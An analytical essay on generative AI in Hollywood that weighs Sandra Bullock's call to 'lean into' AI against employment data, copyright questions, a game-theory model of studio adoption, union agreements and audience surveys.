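Neither Bullock nor Abdy told Boorstin whether the makers of *Practical Magic 2* had used generative AI. The filmmakers physically rebuilt the sisters' house, but they could still have used AI to generate other parts of a shot, such as the sky. If the group is right that most productions now use AI-enabled utility tools, the film very probably used them too, perhaps without its producers thinking about it.

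Abdy's answer may not determine what the studio does next, because new owners will decide its policy on AI. Paramount had completed its $81 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery by October 2026, according to *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026).

### A house that nobody painted

Suppose a third *Practical Magic* needs a wide shot of the sisters' house on a headland at dusk, with a storm coming in, and the production has built only the porch. For much of film history, a matte painter would have painted the rest, originally on glass, and a camera operator would have combined the painting with the live action. More recently, a digital artist would have done this work on a computer.

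The studio could still hire a painter and use AI only to sharpen the finished picture, which is a utility technique. In a human generative workflow, it could train a small model on the production designer's drawings, generate the house from a rough 3D layout and have an artist repaint the roof until it is right. A third option is for an assistant to type a description and pick one of 20 results.

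The group's definition is unclear about the last house. It describes machine-generated material as likenesses, voices, performances or stories, which doesn't cover a house. But it also includes prompt-based tools that replace human creative vision, as this one did. The second part seems closer to what the group means. An audience might not be able to tell the three houses apart, but the Copyright Office would treat them very differently.

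The case is even harder if an effects artist edits the assistant's picture. An artist who lights two windows and moves a tree has certainly made creative decisions, and the Office could protect those changes but not the rest of the house. The group offers no rule for how many changes turn a generated picture into an artist's work, and a producer under pressure will be tempted to decide that a few are enough.

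The scheme's labels also don't depend on how many people the studio employs. The workflow with the custom model would get the same label whether it kept three artists busy for a month or let one do the work of five, because the label records whether somebody controlled the picture, not whether a matte painter lost a job.

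## What AI does to film workers' jobs and pay

Joshua Malina, an actor known for the television drama *Scandal*, replied to Bullock on X: "Spoken like someone who is truly unconcerned about losing her job." The List quotes his post in *Sandra Bullock Tainted Her Reputation With This Hot Take*. His jibe implies that AI threatens most film workers far more than it threatens stars, a claim that can be tested against evidence.

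There is a good economic reason to expect AI to threaten many other film workers more than stars like Bullock. A studio can't easily replace her, but if it wants 300 people in a town square, almost any 300 will do. Producers can also replace individual concept artists (who paint what a film's characters and places might look like), most voice actors and visual-effects crews with other people, and now perhaps with software. The List says actors in the 2023 strike feared that studios would replace background actors with AI, and Netflix already uses it to enlarge crowds. Bullock is also a producer, so cheaper crowds could save her money.

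### From a lost task to a lost job

Suppose an effects artist earns $300 a day and takes a day to rotoscope one difficult shot. An artist interviewed for *The Limits of Disruption*, a study by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, estimated that AI can now get "about 75 percent of the way there", leaving a person to refine the rest. If that also saves three-quarters of the time, the effects artist in our example can finish four such shots a day. That saving is optimistic, because the last corrections are often the slowest.

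Most of the tracing is then gone, but the artist may still have a job, depending on how many shots the studio needs. If it needs no more than before, one artist can do the work of four. But cheaper shots may lead studios to make more films, and if the number of shots quadruples, all four artists keep their work. Either way, pay per shot falls to $75, so a freelancer who charges by the shot must finish four to earn what one used to bring in.

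If studios spend their savings from AI on making more films, caterers could gain work while effects artists still lose it. In the earlier example of a $100 million film, AI cut the bill for effects and post-production from $30 million to $25 million. If the studio spends the whole saving on more films of the same kind, it can make about 5% more of them for the same total spending (100 ÷ 95 ≈ 1.053). Its spending on actors, sets and catering also rises by about 5%. Its spending on effects and post-production falls by about 12%, from $30 million to $26.3 million (25 × 1.053) for every $100 million spent.

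### The forecast of 118,500 jobs

CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (January 2024), the best-known estimate of AI's effect on film jobs, predicted that generative AI would affect about 118,500 of 555,000 US jobs in film, television and animation by 2026, or 21.4%. The Animation Guild, the Concept Art Association, the Human Artistry Campaign and the National Cartoonists Society Foundation commissioned it, according to Cartoon Brew. These groups speak for people whose work AI might replace, so they had a reason to publicise a large number.

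But CVL, a consulting firm, surveyed employers. In November and December 2023 it questioned 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries, half of them in film, television and broadcasting. It combined their answers with federal data on employment and on the tasks that make up each occupation. About a third of the film and television managers expected AI to displace sound editors and 3D modellers. Only 15% said the same of storyboard artists, illustrators and animators, whom the commissioning groups represent, which suggests that the groups didn't tilt the survey in their own favour.

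Some of the answers are hard to believe. Three-quarters of the managers said that AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or merge jobs in their division, but only a quarter said that their company had an AI program. Informal use of chatbots might explain part of the gap, and some managers may have been describing what they expected to happen.

CVL Economics counted a job as "affected" if AI would change enough of its tasks for the employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. This broad definition could include both a sound editor who took over a colleague's duties and one who lost their job. The Los Angeles Times (2024) applied the definition to the tasks within a job, which makes it sound even milder. The forecast left out freelancers, so CVL thought the true number would be higher. The forecast also didn't subtract any new jobs, although 94% of the managers expected AI to create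 some. CVL wrote that the net effect would "not be known for some time".

Later writers left out much of this. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Netflix used AI in 300 shows* still said that AI "could erase or absorb" 118,500 jobs by 2026, without checking the figure against employment so far that year.

### What the employment figures show

No US agency counts jobs affected by AI, so the nearest check is total employment. The monthly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) cover employees of companies that make films and videos. The bureau's *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* also covers cinemas, distributors and music recording, and *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* has earlier figures for the same group. The index *Employment for Information* covers film, video and cinemas and includes self-employed people.

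| What the series covers | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and video production, from the peak | 289,100 (October 2022) | 185,200 (February 2026, preliminary) | −36% |
| Film and video production, from the time of the forecast | 227,800 (December 2023) | 185,200 (February 2026, preliminary) | −19% |
| Film and sound, including cinemas | 426,900 (May 2023) | 328,400 (October 2026, preliminary) | −23% |
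| Film, video and cinemas, including the self-employed (index) | 100.0 (2022) | 84.1 (2025) | −16% |

The 19% fall since December 2023 is probably close to CVL's forecast of 21.4% only by coincidence. The February 2026 figure is preliminary, and the series is erratic. The fall to January was 12%. CVL also started from a total more than twice as large. Production companies lost 42,600 jobs between December 2023 and February 2026, about a third of 118,500, and nobody knows how many of those losses were related to AI. The data rule out the crudest reading of the forecast, that AI would eliminate 118,500 production jobs, because that would have been more than half of all jobs at production companies. They can't show how many of the remaining jobs AI has changed.

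About 59% of the fall from the 2022 peak had already happened by December 2023, when CVL was finishing its survey. Production employment dropped by 35,700 in January 2023 alone. That drop may be partly a statistical artifact, but neither AI nor the strikes can explain it, because ChatGPT was barely two months old and the writers didn't strike until May.

The index that includes self-employed people fell by about 8% in 2023, 7% in 2024 and only 1% in 2025. If AI were the main cause, the losses should have grown as the tools improved. AI may still have done harm by preventing a recovery after the strikes, which would be much harder to detect in the figures than a new wave of layoffs. Employees' jobs have continued to decline in 2026, with TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* (2026) reporting a year-on-year loss of 13,300 in film and sound.

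The unemployment rate among film and sound workers jumped from 10.7% in September 2026 to 19.3% in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The increase deserves little weight unless later months confirm it, because the rate comes from a household survey that reaches few people in any one industry, and employers reported slightly more jobs that month.

Headlines have often overstated the data. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reported data journalist Joseph Politano's finding that US creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years. ChatGPT's release and the retreat from streaming both came at about the start of that period. Museums and the performing arts gained jobs over the same four years, which would be expected if AI were replacing work on screens, but also if audiences were returning to live events after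 the pandemic.

### Strikes, streaming and production abroad

The film business had several reasons besides AI to employ fewer Americans. Streaming services had commissioned far more series than they could sustain. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports that the number of US streaming series rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, then fell to 414 in 2025. The 2023 strikes stopped much of the remaining work for months.

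Production has also moved abroad. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* summarises a report commissioned by several unions. According to that report, the share of the major studios' film cast and crew who worked on films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 72% to 43%. If the studios' total film workforce had stayed the same size, that shift alone would have cut the number of people working on US-shot films by 40%.

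Hall describes a Los Angeles County report from November 2026 with similar findings. The county had 36.3% fewer film and television jobs in 2025 than at its 2022 peak. The report attributes more than three-quarters of the fall in the county's film production since 2019 to market share lost to other places. CVL Economics, which produced the AI forecast, helped produce the report. According to a separate study, Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery put about 2,500 jobs in Greater Los Angeles at potential risk.

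Los Angeles has lost some work to its rivals, but production spending has also been falling internationally, Fuster (2026) reports in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*. Shooting days in the city were nearly 29% below their five-year average in the third quarter of 2026, despite a more generous state tax incentive.

These explanations concern the number of productions and where they take place. AI would mainly change how many people each production needs, which neither market share nor shooting days can measure. Total employment combines the two:

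jobs = number of productions × people per production

To isolate AI's share, a researcher would need both numbers on the right, preferably for each occupation. Even a fall in people per production wouldn't necessarily be due to AI, since a studio that cuts a film's budget hires fewer people whether or not it uses AI. Productivity can also rise without automation. Output per hour in film and sound rose 21% in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, possibly because studios could go on selling finished films while the strikes kept people from making new ones.

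Otis College, an art and design school in Los Angeles, studied AI's effect on California's creative economy and concluded in April 2026 that AI was "not responsible" for the recent job losses. Its companion report, Otis College (2026), says more cautiously that AI is "not the main cause", and the evidence better supports this weaker claim. That report attributes the losses in film and television to the boom and bust in streaming. It also finds that support jobs shrank while the number of creative professionals in the state grew by 2.1% in 2025. The growth figure comes partly from a forecasting model and includes designers and photographers outside film, so it is weak evidence that film artists' jobs are safe. Sony Pictures and the Snap Foundation helped fund the report.

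### What film workers describe

Between January and June 2025, Narayan and colleagues interviewed 15 visual-effects artists with credits on Hollywood blockbusters and analysed news coverage from the same months. Senior people in the news reports said AI was taking over rotoscoping, but junior artists said they were still doing it by hand. "I look at my day and I'm still rotoing," said one, whom the researchers call Jeremy. Interviews can show how AI affects daily work, but they can't measure job losses across the industry.

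The artists found AI useful mainly for early ideas and for ruling out bad approaches. The randomness in generative models limited their use in finished shots. Several artists, often at different companies, may revise a shot over many months, so they need software that gives the same result every time from the same inputs. The interviewees complained of inconsistent characters and lighting that didn't match. One, "Casey", said AI pictures helped win approval for a concept, but artists then had to rebuild everything properly, which "created more work downstream".

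In this study, AI had removed parts of tasks and added others, but had not replaced whole jobs. The interviews are now well over a year old, and some of the faults described may matter less with newer models. The sample may also be too optimistic, because many artists declined to take part, fearing that their frustration with the industry would colour their answers. Narayan and colleagues note that most visual-effects workers have no union, so they can't rely on anything like the actors' agreement if a studio wants to replace them. This supports Malina's distinction between Bullock and everyone else, although there is no proof that AI has yet put these artists out of work.

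Sönmez and Gülay interviewed eight senior Turkish film professionals in writing, editing, effects and post-production for *The New Threshold of Creative Labor* (2026), and found that more work was falling on each person. AI had led employers to expect one person to fill several roles, while some roles shrank. The interviewees described AI as a fast, cheap assistant that handled local culture and characters' inner changes poorly. It also let independent film-makers attempt things they could not otherwise afford. Sönmez and Gülay call this combination a "democratization-precarity paradox". Eight people in an industry with chronically small budgets are a poor guide to Hollywood, but their account shows how AI can make a job worse without eliminating it, a change that would not appear in employment figures.

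CVL Economics expected AI to do the most damage to entry-level jobs, and the BFI, Britain's national film institute, reports similar fears. Rotoscoping is dull, but many effects artists get their first job doing it and meet the people who later hire them. If studios stop hiring beginners, the shortage of experienced artists will appear only 10 or 20 years later.

### Why average pay can rise while workers lose

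There is even less good evidence on pay than on jobs. Average wages in California's creative economy rose 23% in a year, according to Otis College, largely because of new media companies. The Snap Foundation thinks the rise is a sign that most of the lost jobs were in lower-paid positions. Losing those jobs can raise the average a lot even if nobody gets a raise. If three people earn $40,000, $60,000 and $200,000, their average is $100,000, and it rises to $130,000 when the lowest-paid person loses their job.

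Median pay for full-time film and sound workers fell about 2% before inflation, from $1,567 a week in 2024 to $1,534 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, by the economist Christos Makridis, describes a study using Gallup surveys and federal data that found little evidence so far that AI has broadly reduced artists' earnings. The study covers artists in general, so it could miss losses in one trade, such as storyboarding. Neither source measures what studios pay for a shot, a drawing or a recorded line, and AI would probably lower those prices first.

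### Affleck's claim that employment is rising

Ben Affleck said in an interview that films using AI had the same number of people, and "in fact, more people technically are being employed" (Fore, 2026, *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs*). He dismissed predictions that AI would eliminate half of white-collar jobs as "propaganda".

Affleck knows the subject better than most actors, but he has a large financial interest in it. He had sold InterPositive to Netflix, and the article appeared on 2 October 2026, a week before Netflix was due to release his film *Animals*. He didn't name any films to support the claim, give any figures or explain what he meant by "technically". He seems to have based the claim on what he had seen on particular productions.

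Affleck may be right about those productions. A film that adopts new software might well keep its usual crew and add a few engineers. But employment across the industry can fall at the same time. If 100 films employ 200 people each, they provide 20,000 jobs. If only 80 films go ahead and each employs 220 people, they provide 17,600 jobs, which is 2,400 fewer despite the larger crews. Fore sets Affleck's claim against the 49,000 production jobs that the United States lost between 2016 and 2026. That comparison doesn't refute him, because the period begins long before studios had generative AI and the figure includes losses from every cause.

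*Rewriting Hollywood's digital script*, from the UCI School of Social Ecology, reported a gloomier account the same month from union leaders and scholars at a University of California panel. Jillian Arnold of IATSE, the union for film crews, said its members "aren't opposed to new tools" but would not let companies use them to erase human craft. IATSE wants training for crews and a say in how studios use AI. Ellen Crawford, an actor representing SAG-AFTRA, was more concerned about copied faces and voices. The unions also have an interest, since fear of AI strengthens their case for protections. Neither speaker is reported as saying how many jobs AI had already eliminated.

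The media scholar Miranda Banks told the panel that AI had "crashed into an industry already fractured by the streaming gold rush", which fits the employment figures well. Kate Fortmueller, who wrote *Boom to Bust: How Streaming Broke Hollywood Workers* with Banks, pointed to the "army of precarious human labor" behind seamless technology. Casey's rebuilding of AI concepts is an example of such labour. It could also support Affleck's claim, since it is work that AI creates for other people.

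Netflix could test the claim by using its own records to compare the crews of its roughly 300 AI-assisted titles with those of similar earlier titles. It could count days worked and pay as well as names in the credits, since a crew of the same size may have worked half as long. Netflix is not known to have published such a comparison.

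## Does it follow that Hollywood should adopt AI?

Bullock gave one reason for leaning into AI: "it's here". That alone doesn't justify leaning into it, since harmful things such as burglary are here too. Many outlets took her to be advising Hollywood to adopt AI, but reaching that advice from her reason takes several more steps. She supplied some of them and left out others, as people do in conversation.

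| Step | What Bullock said | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The technology exists and will not go away | "It's here" | That it will stay |
| 2. Refusing it will not stop others | Only that some people will use it for evil | Nearly all of it |
| 3. Those who understand and use it can shape its use | We have to "understand it" and use it constructively | That using it brings influence |
| 4. Some uses do more good than harm if people are careful | There is "a place for it", and we must be "incredibly cautious" | That the good outweighs the harm |
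| So film people should adopt it | "We have to lean into it" | That "we" means film people and that leaning in means adopting |

Bullock may not believe all of this, but other film people have said most of the missing parts aloud.

### Sora closed, but AI video didn't

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, closed the app and website for Sora, one of the best-known AI video products, ten days after Bullock said AI was here. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) had announced a video model with dialogue and sound, along with an app for making and sharing clips. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model, was 24 September.

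The A.V. Club's *Sandra Bullock thinks we need to make peace with our AI overlords* used Sora's coming closure to criticize AI's celebrity supporters. The article called it "interesting" that they were speaking up just when AI companies seemed close to collapse, and it also cited 30,000 layoffs at the software company Oracle. But OpenAI's reason for closing Sora suggests a shift in priorities rather than a collapse. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora used a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, and OpenAI preferred to use its share on products for businesses. Sora's researchers stayed on to work on simulating the physical world for robots.

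Rivals such as Google and xAI carried on with AI video, and in October The Information published *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. According to Yang's (2026) account of that report, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* ("OpenAI reportedly plans to 'revive' Sora"), OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up that would turn it into a professional tool for film-makers. The start-up's founders are DreamWorks co-founder Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former Dropbox executive. OpenAI and the start-up had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the trained model.

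The first premise is therefore true of AI video in general but not of any particular product, which matters to a studio deciding what to buy. Disney's planned partnership with OpenAI, worth about $1 billion, ended when Sora did. A product's effects can also outlast it. A critic quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said that Sora had gotten people used to doubting whatever they saw online, and that the consequences "will reverberate even if the app is gone".

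A technology can survive and still fall out of use in film. In the 1980s, media companies used computers to colour black-and-white classics, but directors protested, audiences lost interest and the practice faded, even though the software kept improving. Whether AI is "here" in Hollywood depends partly on what people there decide, so the fact that it is here can't settle whether they should adopt it.

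### Two studios

The actor Demi Moore stated the second premise more bluntly than Bullock. At the Cannes film festival in May 2026, she said that fighting AI was "a battle that we will lose", according to Good Morning America's *Demi Moore says fight against AI is 'a battle'* (2026). One reason to think she is right is that competition can push studios to use AI even if they would all prefer to do without it.

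Suppose two studios are each deciding whether to use AI to replace some of the people in their films. The numbers below are assumptions. They stand for everything a studio cares about, including profit and reputation.

| | Studio B refrains | Studio B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Studio A refrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Studio A adopts** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

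If B refrains, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by refraining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by refraining. Adopting is better for A by one point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both adopt and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each studio head could truthfully say that refusing alone would only hurt the studio, and both studios would still end up worse off.

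The result depends on the payoffs. Joint adoption is worse here because a studio loses its cost advantage once its rival has the same tools, while any dislike among viewers remains. If both studios would get 4 by adopting, there is no dilemma and they should adopt. This is probably true of utility tools such as wire removal.

Now suppose viewers dislike AI performers so much that a studio adopting AI alone gets only 2. Each studio then does best by doing whatever it expects its rival to do. Repeating that AI is here could therefore help make it true by changing what the studios expect of each other. This is a better reason to worry about what The A.V. Club calls "AI normalization" among stars than the idea that the industry is about to collapse.

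### What an agreement can and can't do

A promise to refrain doesn't solve the original dilemma, because each studio gains a point by breaking it. A binding agreement can solve it if the penalty for adopting is more than one point. With damages of 1.5 points, for example, refraining is the better choice whatever the rival does. A studio that adopts alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets by refraining. If its rival adopts, it gets 0.5 by adopting too and 1 by refraining.

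Hollywood has something like this for synthetic performers in the actors' four-year contract. In June, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reported that the contract had been ratified. Reaching the deal through a union is an advantage because US antitrust law largely exempts terms reached in collective bargaining, whereas rival studios that agreed among themselves not to use a technology could face an antitrust suit.

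Awards can also change the incentive to use AI. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences now limits its acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", Good Morning America reports. This makes no difference to a producer who never expected an Oscar, but it could matter a good deal to a studio choosing a lead for a prestige drama.

Producers outside the agreement limit what it can achieve. Suppose a foreign producer uses AI freely and competes with both studios. Each studio loses 2 points to this competition if both refrain from using AI, and half a point if both adopt it. Joint restraint then gives each studio 3 − 2 = 1, while joint adoption gives each 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the agreement now makes them worse off. It helps them only if each studio's loss to outsiders is less than one point greater under joint restraint than under joint adoption.

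Outsiders are already ahead of the big studios in adopting AI. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) says that specialist AI studios and independent producers have adopted it most aggressively, followed by Netflix and Amazon's MGM. According to TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’*, Katzenberg has announced his own AI-focused studio, and an AI-generated trailer, *The Gifted*, won a competition offering $2.5 million towards a full film. But a film made with AI won't necessarily take customers from its competitors, as the poor sales of South Korea's *Run to the West* showed.

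Fans are a different kind of outsider because they don't compete for a film's budget or hire its crew. They do little to undermine an agreement about jobs, but they do undermine one about the use of actors' faces, since they can keep copying Bullock whatever the studios sign. Studios can try to bring fans into an agreement by offering them something. Bi (2026) reports in *Sora关门、TikTok开门* ("Sora closes, TikTok opens") that in August 2026 Disney gave TikTok creators permission to use material from hundreds of its films and other titles. That may attract people who want real footage, but someone who wants an AI-generated Bullock doesn't need a clip.

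### Refusing in order to bargain

Performers can also refuse AI to get better terms, although Moore treats refusal as an attempt to stop it altogether. In December 2025 the British union Equity asked film and television performers if they were ready to refuse digital scans on set to get adequate protection from AI. Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV* reports that 99.6% of those who voted said yes. Turnout was 75% of 7,746 eligible members, according to Screen Daily, so nearly three-quarters of those eligible said they were ready to refuse.

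The ballot is the best evidence here of what working performers think because so many of them answered, though it was not binding and the union that wrote the question wanted a yes vote. It shows that they were willing to refuse to be scanned until they got protections. They may not have opposed all scanning, since even someone who expected to be scanned every year had good reason to vote yes.

Eleven months later Equity had an offer from Pact, which represents British producers. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) describes the offer's AI protections as collective, and Equity calls them the first of their kind in UK film and television, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026). The three-year offer also raises minimum fees, by 24.1% for films with budgets above £50 million. Equity recommended that members accept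 it in a vote that closed on 30 November, EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) reports. The outcome is not yet known.

Nobody can say how much of the offer was due to the threat, since the two sides were negotiating a new agreement anyway. But producers would have struggled to carry out their scanning plans if nearly every actor had refused. Refusing gives workers much less leverage when the studio can get what it needs elsewhere. A single effects artist who refuses to use AI, for example, can expect the work to go to another company.

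### Understanding AI without using it

Reese Witherspoon, the actor and producer, advocates the third premise. On 15 April 2026, the day before Bullock's interview, she urged women on Instagram to learn about AI. She had asked ten women at a book club whether they used it, and only three did. According to the Miami Herald, she said technology "just speeds past you" if you don't have some understanding of it from the beginning.

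Andrews, writing for the entertainment site Nerdbot, objected to the same step in Bullock's answer. Andrews argued that people should observe and understand AI to see how destructive it is to creative work, but that this "does not mean" they have to lean into it or use it. This is logically correct, since a union negotiator, for example, can study digital replicas closely enough to write rules for them without making one.

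Using AI teaches some things that reading about it doesn't. The effects artists whom Narayan and colleagues interviewed had tried putting AI pictures into finished shots, so they knew that the pictures often failed there. A director who had seen only a sales demonstration could easily have missed this. But a few people can run such tests and tell the others what they find, and a studio can try a tool for a month and then reject it. The commentator Weeks similarly distinguishes learning AI from learning to think critically about it in *Everyone's mad at Reese Witherspoon because she told women to learn AI*.

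The other half of the premise, that users can shape how others use AI, is weaker. Knowledge of AI helps people use influence well but doesn't give it to them. A junior artist who becomes excellent at AI-assisted rotoscoping may keep a job longer but gains no say over the studio's policy. Ben Affleck had influence because he owned a company that Netflix wanted, and British actors had it because producers needed their faces.

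Andrews also rejected Abdy's description of AI as a tool, arguing that a hammer does something people can't safely do with their bare hands, while AI does work that many people could do, only faster and cheaper and by "poaching the work of others". The first part of this argument would also exclude digital editing programs, which do faster what people once did by hand with scissors and tape, yet few would deny that they are tools. The complaint about poaching is much stronger, because editing programs don't depend on copying other editors' films.

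Andrews also complains that Abdy "immediately used Bullock's comments" to justify the use of AI in film-making. The transcript partly supports this. Abdy began her answer on the studio's strategy with "like Sandra said, it's here" and cited Bullock again at the end. Within a minute, she had used Bullock's answer about fan videos to support her own answer about studio production.

But Abdy cited Bullock for acknowledging and understanding AI, not for any particular use of it, and she didn't repeat the phrase "lean into". The word "acknowledge" was Abdy's own, from a moment earlier when she interrupted Bullock. The idea of AI as a production tool was also Abdy's. Bullock could hardly have prevented Abdy from citing her this way, but her remarks would have been harder to use for someone else's argument if she had said more clearly whom she meant by "we".

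### From some uses to adoption

The fourth premise is easy to accept because it claims only that some use of AI does more good than harm. If AI can safely erase a stunt wire and nobody minds, the premise is true. But the conclusion is about AI as a whole, and one good use is a reason to adopt only that use, so the case for wire removal doesn't justify casting an AI-generated actor in a lead role.

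In *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, the producer Cary Woods (2026) makes a broader case by comparing AI with sound, digital cameras and computer-generated images, none of which "eliminated the need for creative vision". That is true, but sound eliminated the need for cinema orchestras, and thousands of musicians lost their work. AI could likewise put people out of work even if films still need creative vision. Woods does want limits on the use of people's work and likeness, with permission and payment, and says that setting boundaries "does not close the door to innovation".

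Another difficulty is that Bullock made being careful a condition but also said some people won't be. A studio can't make scammers careful by being careful itself. But scammers can use AI whether or not Hollywood does, so a studio that gave it up would do almost nothing to protect Bullock's fans from them. The harm from fraud is a good argument for laws and better policing of platforms, but a poor one against using AI to extend a painted sky.

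Using AI carefully on set also doesn't settle the question of where a model's training material came from. The Human Artistry Campaign, an alliance of creative groups, launched a campaign on this issue, "Stealing Isn't Innovation", on 22 January 2026. More than 700 artists signed, including Scarlett Johansson and *Pluribus* creator Vince Gilligan, according to Engadget's *A-List creatives sign up to fight AI*.

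The List names several signatories as examples of Bullock's peers who are "against" AI in the arts, but the campaign's text is milder. The campaign asks AI companies to obtain material through licences and partnerships, and says that with this approach "it is possible to have it all", both advanced AI and respect for creators' rights (quoted in Complete Music Update, 2026). A signatory could agree with everything Bullock said, provided the constructive uses she had in mind relied on licensed material.

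The campaign argues that existing deals between AI companies and copyright owners prove that a licensing market is viable, according to IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026). The deals prove this for large catalogues with one owner, but finding and paying the owners of millions of individual pictures would be much harder. The deals don't show whether anyone could do that at a price AI companies would pay.

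The premises support adopting particular uses of AI where the people affected have agreed and the benefit is clear. They don't show that every film-maker has to use AI, or that someone who declines has failed to understand it.

### Who wants what, and why

Most of the prominent people in this argument have something to gain from their side of it.

| Speaker | Position | Main reason | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
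| Reese Witherspoon | Learn about AI and use it | Women risk being "left behind" at work | Founded a production company |
| Demi Moore | Find ways to work with it | Fighting it will fail | A star with a valuable likeness |
| Cary Woods | Use it within limits | It may put new things on screen | Cheaper production helps producers |
| Guillermo del Toro | Refuse to use it | Its makers ignore the consequences | His name as a director rests on his own craft |
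| "Stealing Isn't Innovation" | License the training material | Companies took work without permission | Licences would pay creators |

Witherspoon's concern is with work in general, not film. She wrote that women's jobs are three times more likely to be automated and that women use AI 25% less than men. Braine (2026), in *Reese Witherspoon clarifies AI stance amid backlash over comments*, notes that research involving the UN's labour agency supports her figures. But the figures don't quite support her advice to learn AI, because if software can do a whole job, learning to use it may only make someone the last person to hold that job.

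Many commenters took her post for a paid advertisement. She replied that nobody was paying her and that she didn't think computers should replace humanity. The A.V. Club also pointed out that in 2022 she had announced that her company would make films and series from NFTs, a kind of digital collectible whose market later collapsed. This is a fair reason to doubt her judgment about technology, but it doesn't affect whether the figures about women's jobs are right.

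An article in Fortune (2026) says the real divide is between business leaders, "who are all in", and everyone else. Bullock, Witherspoon and Woods fit this account because they are all producers, but Moore fits it less well. She saw "beautiful" aspects in working with AI, but said people were "probably not" doing enough to protect themselves.

When asked by email for his position on AI, del Toro, who directed *Pan's Labyrinth* and *The Shape of Water*, wrote, "I'd rather die." In WBHM's *Filmmaker Guillermo del Toro says ‘I’d rather die’ than use generative AI*, he compares some technology entrepreneurs to Victor Frankenstein, who creates something without considering the consequences, and he calls for a pause. He was promoting his own *Frankenstein* at the time, so the comparison also suited his publicity. He made that film for Netflix, which, as Gerut observes, has pressed on with AI regardless.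 His refusal controls only his own work, which may be all he wants from it. A less famous director might have to give up work to refuse AI.

The A.V. Club says AI is spreading, "particularly among the Oscar set", and mentions Steven Soderbergh's plans to use a lot of it. The Hollywood Reporter's Steven Zeitchik told Good Morning America that actors who embrace AI are "still the exception, not the rule". A list of famous names can't show which is right, because journalists write about the actors who speak up.

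### What audiences accept

The List says that Bullock's remarks "lit the internet aflame" and quotes a few hostile posts from X along with Joshua Malina's reply. Those posts show that some people were angry, but surveys are a much better guide to public opinion. The most detailed survey, YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), asked 1,106 American adults in October 2025 about 15 uses of AI in film, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

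| Use by film-makers | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual effects | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Editing footage and assembling scenes | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Making an actor look younger | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Making trailers | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% | 18% |
| Recreating dead actors | 18% | 59% | 23% |
| An AI character in a role a human would normally play | 18% | 65% | 17% |
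| Replacing all actors | 11% | 75% | 14% |

The answers depend so strongly on how AI is used that asking whether the public is for or against it in film makes little sense. The result for trailers is effectively a tie, and it covers only trailers made by film-makers, so it doesn't measure what people think of a stranger making one with Bullock's face. A survey of viewers by Hub Entertainment Research (2025) comes closer to that question. It found that 61% were worried about unauthorised use of personal likeness, slightly more than the 57% worried about lost jobs.

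Luminate found a similar pattern in its American survey. More people were comfortable than uncomfortable with AI for sound effects, visual effects, animation and dubbing, and they were most uncomfortable with using it to replace actors. About a third were indifferent to AI in production.

Young adults object to some uses of AI in film more than some older groups do. In YouGov's survey, 55% of adults under 30 found AI trailers unacceptable, against 30% of those aged 30 to 44. Adults under 30 were also less accepting of AI effects than people over 65, but they were the age group most willing to accept making actors look younger. These groups are small, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful, but the gap over trailers is too large to dismiss. The research firm NRG found in 2026 that nearly two-thirds of Generation Z respondents thought it unacceptable to create main characters with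 AI, according to Film Pro's *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»* ("Generation Z against 'AI slop'").

British survey results depend on the wording. In October 2025, 53% of adults told YouGov that they would not engage with content if they knew AI had created or co-created it, and 26% said they would. In July 2026, 44% accepted AI performers as background characters in advertisements (YouGov, 2026). Someone could easily give both answers, because an AI extra in an advertisement is a smaller use of AI than a film made with it.

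People's survey answers may not match what they watch. Over half of YouGov's American respondents said that an AI-generated character would make them less interested in a live-action film, but only 41% thought they could spot one. *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old from Nashville, who noticed something odd in an animated part of Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in August 2026 and found it "really off-putting". Roth drew heavy criticism online after admitting that some scenes used generative AI. Viewers can't object to AI they don't notice, and a studio that looks only at its viewing figures may conclude that they don't mind it.

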